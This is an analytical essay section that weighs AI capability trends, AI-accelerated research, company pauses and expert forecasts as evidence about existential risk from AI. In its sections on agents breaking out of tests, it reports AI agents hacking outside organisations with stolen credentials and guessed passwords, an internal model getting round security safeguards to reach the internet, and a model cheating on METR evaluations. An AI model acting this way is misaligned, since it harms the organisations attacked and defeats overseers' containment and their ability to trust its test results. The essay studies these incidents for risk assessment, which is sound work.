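When Ord was writing *The Precipice*, the leading systems were programs such as AlphaGo, which learned to beat people at games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error that rewards whatever leads to a win. Such a program has no information about human values and pursues a win however hard an opponent tries to stop it. Ord's book warned of a far more capable agent of this kind. Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing and are not agents unless someone builds them into one. Their training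 text contains so much about how people treat one another that Ord thought the problem had shifted from informing AI about ethics to making it care. He also suggested that learning from human text might bring AI quickly to about human level, after which progress might stop or slow.

Part of this reassurance no longer holds. Companies returned to reinforcement learning to train language models on work that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming, and built agents that use computers for hours at a time. In mathematics, at least, progress has not stopped at the human level. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. But today's models still know far more about human values than AlphaGo did, and Ord's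 plateau may still exist for work that can't be marked automatically. Ord was still discussing the limits of imitation learning in an August 2025 interview with The Trajectory.

Ord feared that competition between Microsoft and Google would make it harder for AI companies to stop if a system looked dangerous. He also pointed to efforts to govern AI, namely American controls on chip exports, the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and new safety institutes in the United States and Britain. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

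Worried and unworried observers expected different things from the years that followed.

| Kind of evidence | Worried observers expected | Unworried observers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability | Exponential growth, and then acceleration as AI takes over AI research | A plateau, or test scores that carry over poorly to real work |
| Behaviour of the systems | Agents that break rules to reach a goal, more so as they improve | Ordinary faults that testing and security can fix |
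| Response of firms and governments | Competition overrides caution | Accidents lead to safeguards, as in other industries |

Evidence about the pace of AI progress mostly affects the first factor in Ord's 10% estimate, his 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity will be created this century. A forecaster who became certain of this would only double Ord's estimate, to 20%. To go higher, she would have to raise the chance of losing control of such AI, and the behaviour of AI systems and the response to it are better evidence about that.

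### How fast capability has grown

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In August 2025, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the forum user tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at 80%, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

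One reader of the 2025 discussion had called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, because one of its curves reached four hours by the end of 2025. He was right that this would not happen in 2025, but the curve was only a few months early, which is too small an error to refute the scenario.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark scores, has also climbed steadily. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest at the time. Epoch estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских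 задач* (2026). Naam says that a rise of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the four months in METR's own chart. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

METR tried to widen its measure in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are improving and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found continued exponential growth in some abilities. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of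 AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and people were better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments.

A test by the research firm SemiAnalysis also found large gaps. It gave agents up to eight hours for realistic jobs in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the jobs and that no agent completed any of the legal ones. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity.

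The most useful figures come from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help, and its *Research acceleration* shows a large improvement over seven months.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage at these success rates more than doubled in seven months.

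Naam draws a less dramatic conclusion from the same source. He estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Whether the gap is closing matters more than its size, because a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

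AI capabilities have kept growing exponentially, as worried observers expected, at least on tasks a computer can mark. But the sceptics were right that a "four-hour task" on a benchmark translates to much less than four hours of somebody's job.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to check such a claim. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's unpublished data and interviewing about 15 employees.

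They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. This estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) |
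| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| Employees' guesses at their own productivity | about 12 times | The Indian Express |

METR gave the employees' guesses very little weight, because people answered quickly in informal polls and an individual's productivity is different from the company's rate of progress. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI.

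Few people can check this, because METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but says that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. Infobae also reports METR's own reservations that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

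Naam attributes some of Anthropic's gain to catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year also suggests a milder acceleration, since it is only 1.17 times Epoch's 14, though the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

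The result still supports the worried observers, because many experts had expected less. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A forecaster who shared Greenblatt's view should move only part of the way towards METR's figure, since his upper figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

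Even a doubled pace need not lead to an explosion. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company takes four months to develop a generation of models, and that each generation speeds up research enough to cut the next one's development time by 30%. Development times are then 4 months, 2.8 months, 1.96 months and so on, and any number of generations would fit within about 13.3 months. But if each generation also takes 43% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel and development time stays at four months.

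Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether research runs into bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times and are not confident in their conclusion. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the key ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, and Amodei says models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement.

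Some reactions have been much stronger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. According to the magazine, even in the AI safety community most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

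### Earlier arrival and total risk

As with any transition risk, the earlier arrival of advanced AI raises the total risk of catastrophe only if it leaves people less prepared, which depends on what else speeds up.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only one and a half times as fast. Dangerous systems that were two years away would then arrive in one, after the equivalent of only a year and a half of safety research at the old pace. If safety research also doubled in speed, the systems would still arrive sooner, but with as much safety research done as before. Laws would still lag, because faster research does not make parliaments legislate faster.

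There is some sign that work on AI safety is increasing. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers documented on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. But more hours don't necessarily mean more progress. Before raising her estimate because of METR's findings, a forecaster should ask whether they change her view of preparation or only of timing.

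### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases.

| Disclosed | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw |
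| 30 July | Anthropic | A review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | A model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's configuration gave it internet access |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May; in one case it guessed passwords |

Google disclosed its cases only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. In September, an internal OpenAI model got round security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

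METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Earlier that summer, METR (2026) had tried to measure the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same software, though it thinks the wording of instructions can also affect the rate.

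Worried observers had predicted something like this for years. They argued that an agent pursuing a narrow goal hard enough would treat rules and barriers as obstacles, even without malice, and would get past more of them as it became more capable. Their prediction that nobody would know how to convey human values to a machine has held up less well. Models trained on human writing can usually explain why breaking into a company is wrong, which makes it, if anything, more troubling that some did it.

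Gebru and Bender see the cases as security failures. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, they argue that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the manufacturer to its product. Meta's explanation fits this view, since the agent could not have attacked anyone if the test had actually been sealed. It also fits the other view, because somebody decided to seal the test for fear of what the agent might do.

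Whether the behaviour fades as companies fix it would help decide between the two views, and so far it has not clearly faded. The September episode came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Tamindir reports that in SemiAnalysis's test the models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. However, none of the known cases came near a catastrophe, and not all independent reviewers have been alarmed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, although it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

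### The Hugging Face attack as an update

Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of existential catastrophe from AI is 40% if alignment is hard and zero if it is an ordinary engineering problem. Zero is too low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The sceptic thinks there is a 2.5% chance that alignment is hard, so her estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1%, while the worried forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance, so his is 20%.

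The forecaster now has to estimate how likely it was that, by the end of 2026, a leading company's agents would break into an outside organisation during a test. If alignment is hard, 80% seems reasonable. The probability is harder to estimate if alignment is an ordinary engineering problem. Several companies were running vast numbers of tests on agents with real hacking skills, so one badly sealed test could easily have led to such an attack even then.

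| Chance of the attack if alignment is an ordinary problem | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic, from 1% | Worried forecaster, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.1% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 3.7% | 32.0% |

The middle row seems most defensible. In that row, the attack raises the sceptic's estimate by more than half and the worried forecaster's by almost a quarter.

Applying the ratio of 1.6 again for Anthropic, Meta and Google would overcount the evidence, because the companies train and test their agents in similar ways. It would take the sceptic to 5.8% and the worried forecaster to 34.7%.

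The September episode is better evidence, because OpenAI had already received a serious warning. Suppose another failure of containment within two months had a 60% chance if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is not. Given that ratio of 2, the sceptic would move from 1.6% to 3.0% and the worried forecaster from 24.6% to 30.5%. Both estimates would fall again if agents kept improving for a long period without further cases.

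### What companies and governments have done

Worried observers seem to have overstated their long-standing argument that no company could risk slowing down alone. After the September episode OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models, and on 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

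UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, as well as postponing training, has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work. More than 100 other employees are to follow, though smaller research runs continue. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. It has begun a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to competitive pressure.

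These delays are short compared with the pace of progress. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8% in 14 days, 27% in six weeks, and 41% to 67% in 60 to 90 days. Waiting to use a new model is also a weaker measure than a halt, since researchers can continue working with the previous one. Companies do not withhold models for long. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, within about two months of halting its predecessor.

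The voluntary promises behind such measures have been less reliable than the measures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway. The delay is good evidence that its leaders take the risk seriously, but weak evidence about what they would do if a rival were ahead.

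In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international co-operation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, opposed it. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The EU's AI Act is binding, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models that break it.

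By November Amodei was arguing that only legislation could make every company comply. He wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators with the same access as employees. He still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lotz reports that on the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

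Outside review has improved, though it still depends on the companies' permission. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, so METR's reviewers are willing to disagree in public. But they cannot compel anyone to act. Mother Jones contrasts them with bank examiners, who are much more strictly independent.

If the Hugging Face attack raised the worried forecaster's estimate to 24.6%, the response would have to cut the risk in a world where alignment is hard from 40% to 32.5% to bring him back to 20%. To bring the sceptic back to 1%, it would have to cut that risk further, to about 25%. A few weeks' delay is unlikely to do that, but a law requiring every developer to meet a high standard before training might. A forecaster who starts from Ord's 10% should count only the measures that exceed the response he expected. The company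 delays arguably do, but the revoked executive order and the voluntary accord that replaced it probably do not.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against alarm is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, but argue that it will change the world over decades, as those technologies did, and that people will remain in control of it.

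They start by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Methods can improve very quickly while products and adoption advance slowly, and benchmark scores measure only the methods. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In medicine or aviation, where mistakes kill people, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

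They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can do large-scale harm only with access to money, machines and networks, and people decide how much access to grant. People can therefore control AI systems without first solving alignment. Engineers already limit software's permissions, monitor it, keep backups and build in ways to shut it off. On this view, a system that misread its instructions badly enough to wreck a country would have failed at many smaller jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one.

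They worry less about racing than Ord does, because companies that sell unsafe products often lose customers, and regulators can set rules for each industry. They would put much of the defence against misuse outside the models, for example in better software security. Since nobody knows which catastrophe to expect, they favour making society resilient over restricting AI to a few companies, which could leave everyone dependent on those few.

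Several findings from 2026 support their view. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, the kind of unevenness their view predicts. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as unsurprised that METR's models did badly on open-ended tasks. The break-ins also illustrate their point about control, because tighter permissions and properly sealed tests would have prevented at least some of the break-ins.

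People who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to the industry's claims about itself, according to Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. But one such indicator, revenue growth, is accelerating, which is harder for them to explain. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight-fold so far in 2026. Revenue that starts small can grow fast for a while without transforming an economy, but this growth does not fit a technology that will take decades to find customers.

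Their argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, whereas a hospital must satisfy regulators before it lets an agent treat patients. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. An organisation also doesn't have to adopt agents to be harmed by them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

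## What forecasting panels, surveys and risk assessments show over time

The worked updates for nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI all start from Ord's figures, which are one person's judgement. Since 2022 several organisations have put similar questions to large groups of people, and a few have repeated the questions. If the odds had clearly changed, the answers should have shifted somewhat too.

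### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then in a mixed team, and then read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and good arguments. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict one another's forecasts.

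The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians by cause.

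| Cause, by 2100 | Kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Leaves fewer than 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

The AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance that it would end the species. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end the species. So even forecasts made by one group at the same time can rank the dangers differently depending on the outcome.

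The causes in the middle column add up to about 8%, one percentage point less than the total, and the difference could reflect risks the table doesn't list. This sum is only a rough check, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. On Metaculus, where different people answered each question, the separate causes of catastrophe once added up to 14%. One reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that the separate figures can also add up to more than the total, since a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 does not rule out a biological one in 2060.

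Four months of discussion changed very few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they mostly looked for confirmation of what they already thought, knowing that they couldn't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

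Participants have also offered more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the details in the meantime, and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute then tried again with fewer people and much more time. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants. The worried group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood one another well by the end, but hardly converged. They expected the best of their short-range questions to narrow a 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

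However, the two sides' answers to other questions were closer. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people across nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a broader set of AI disasters, which included the loss of half the world's population, the worried group gave a 40% chance over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30%. At a constant annual risk, 30% over a thousand years would mean about 2.7% by 2100, over twenty times the sceptics' 0.12%. The broader definition explains some of that difference, but the sceptics presumably also expected most of the danger to come later. Rapid AI progress since then counts against them less than it may seem to, because they already expected very capable AI this century and still thought an existential catastrophe in that time was extremely unlikely.

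### Why the experts' lower figure is not a trend

The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its 2026 expert panel, LEAP, and put them to a group of AI models that September.

| Global catastrophe by 2100 | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 9% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | 20% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP, May–June 2026 | 10% | 5% |
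| Four AI models, September 2026 | 19% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk halves in the four years between the two rows, but the rows cover different people, whom the institute found in different ways. The shorter window explains very little of the drop, because if the annual risk stays constant, 20% over the 78 years from 2022 becomes 19% over the 74 years from 2026.

The tournament's organisers had trouble finding experts willing to spend months debating existential risk. About 42% of the experts who took part had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the announcement suspected that anyone willing to join was already unusually open to alarming arguments. The 20% also includes the views of specialists in weapons and disease, whereas LEAP's experts work on AI. LEAP also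 takes much less of its participants' time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

A change in who answers can even reverse a trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel in 2022 consists of 60% worried experts, who put the risk at 18%, and 40% unworried ones, who put it at 3%. The average is 12%. By 2026 every expert has raised their estimate by a third, to 24% or 4%, but only 20% of the new panel are worried experts, so the average falls by a third, to 8%.

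Superforecasters would make a better comparison, since LEAP takes them from a pool maintained by the company Good Judgment, and most of them earned their place in the geopolitical tournaments of the early 2010s. But the institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives only the experts' medians for events that kill a tenth of humanity. For smaller disasters, it reports that superforecasters put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Someone can expect a disaster of that size and still think AI very unlikely to kill 800 million people, so we can't infer from these answers whether the superforecasters' 2% estimate has changed.

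The AI models' figures come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models. At launch, two were from OpenAI and two were from Anthropic.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI, LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from AI, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
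| Catastrophe from any cause, LEAP experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' risk estimates roughly match the experts' for this decade but are much higher for the rest of the century. They also vary between models. For AI catastrophe by 2050, the estimate from Anthropic's Opus 5 was 1.5% and the one from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 7.5%.

In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, which is some reason to take AIRO seriously. But the test can only score questions that have already resolved. The models were also presumably trained on a lot of the writing on this subject, and AIRO's 19% and 12.3% are very close to the 20% and 12% the tournament's experts gave. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, AIRO's estimates are partly derived from those experts' and a forecaster should not count them as a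 separate opinion.

AIRO's main advantage is that it can ask the models the same questions repeatedly at little cost. It will still have the recruitment problem, because the institute replaces the models as better ones appear. If the figure jumps on the day a new model joins, nobody will know whether events or the change of model caused it. The institute could separate the two effects by keeping the old model running alongside its successor and giving both the same news.

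### Asking the same question again

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate the chance that the long-run result will be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

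The unchanged median is weak evidence that the risk has stayed the same, because answers to this question would hardly show the most important change, which is faster progress. The question assumes that such machines will arrive and sets no deadline, so expecting them sooner need not change a respondent's answer. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers thought the machines had an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median risk stayed at 5%. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 5% if the machines arrive, and raises the chance that they arrive this century from 70% to 90%. Her estimate of the risk from machines that arrive this century rises from 3.5% to 4.5%, but her survey answer is still 5%. People also like round numbers, so the median may not move even if many respondents who would once have said 3% now say 5%.

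Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is within the range found in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The comparison is rough because "catastrophe" is a looser term than extinction. With only 103 respondents, the newer survey also has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way, so it would not reveal a modest rise in concern.

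Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. In the long run, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity and 29.1% expected it to be bad. These answers are compatible, because someone can give a technology a 10% chance of disaster and still expect it to turn out well. The largest group, 37.9%, thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

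LEAP is the only series here that follows the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how respondents who took part in both the first and eighth surveys, about nine months apart, rated the future importance of AI. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved from favouring "technology of the decade" to favouring "technology of the century". Changes in who took part cannot explain these shifts. The question measures AI's expected impact rather than its danger, but LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes catastrophe much more likely.

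In principle, an individual's repeated estimates can also be compared over time. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate from 5%, while Ord has not changed his total. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25% in 2023, and at 25% by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the later figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, although Amodei said that things might go "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton had spoken of a 10% chance. Asked in December 2024 whether he had changed his mind, he answered "not really" and gave 10% to 20%. A graph of Hinton's figures would show a rise that he did not think had happened.

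Verbal warnings are even harder to compare. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November, Mother Jones had quoted him as saying there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. "Reasonable" might mean 2% or 20%. The magazine's account suggests that timing has changed most. People who used to expect the worst dangers in about a decade now expect them within a few years, which raises their estimate for 2030 far more than their estimate for 2100.

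Journalists are also much more likely to quote a researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is high than one who puts it at 0.1%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high". A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* observed a similar bias in surveys of people who work on AI safety, because few people take up that work unless they are already worried. Safety work and press coverage have both grown since 2020, so the number of alarming quotations would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

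### A looser definition of catastrophe

An MIT study published in June 2026 seems far more alarming than any of these panels. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, according to the Australian trade publication IDM. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

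The two groups were answering different questions. In the MIT study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about 1/800 of LEAP's threshold. LEAP's forecasts for slow AI progress imply that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will add up to more than the MIT study's $100 billion threshold within four years, although AI will not have caused all of them.

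LEAP's experts give much higher probabilities when the panel uses a looser definition. For an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, the median expert's figures imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, a quarter of the 62% for 2050. The 16% is fifty times the same panel's figure for a catastrophe by 2030 and, unlike that figure, does not obviously conflict with MIT's.

The 18 risks also don't yield an overall probability. If each had exactly a 10% chance of coming true by 2030, the probability of at least one doing so would be 85% if they were independent, but could be close to 10% if they were all different descriptions of the same few events. The categories do overlap, since a cyberattack could also concentrate power or spread disinformation.

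The study is more useful for comparing risks within its own definition. When the experts imagined everyone adopting cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Only some of these have an obvious route to existential catastrophe. A rise in the MIT figures could therefore be very bad news for governments but give a forecaster little reason to change Ord's 10%.

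### Assessments without probabilities

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a risk assessment required by Congress, covering asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Unlike most panels, RAND directly assessed whether the risk was rising or falling. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

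RAND's verdict is hard to turn into an update, though. The law defines a global catastrophe as something that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation, which is a looser standard than the death of a tenth of humanity. RAND also gives no overall probability, so a forecaster can't tell a rise of 1% from a doubling. And its researchers read the same news as everyone else, so their verdict adds little for a forecaster who has already updated on that news.

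The better-known Doomsday Clock has the same weakness. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, has used the Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The Clock stood at 100 seconds to midnight in January 2020. The *Bulletin* moved it to 90 seconds in 2023, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026, the closest ever.

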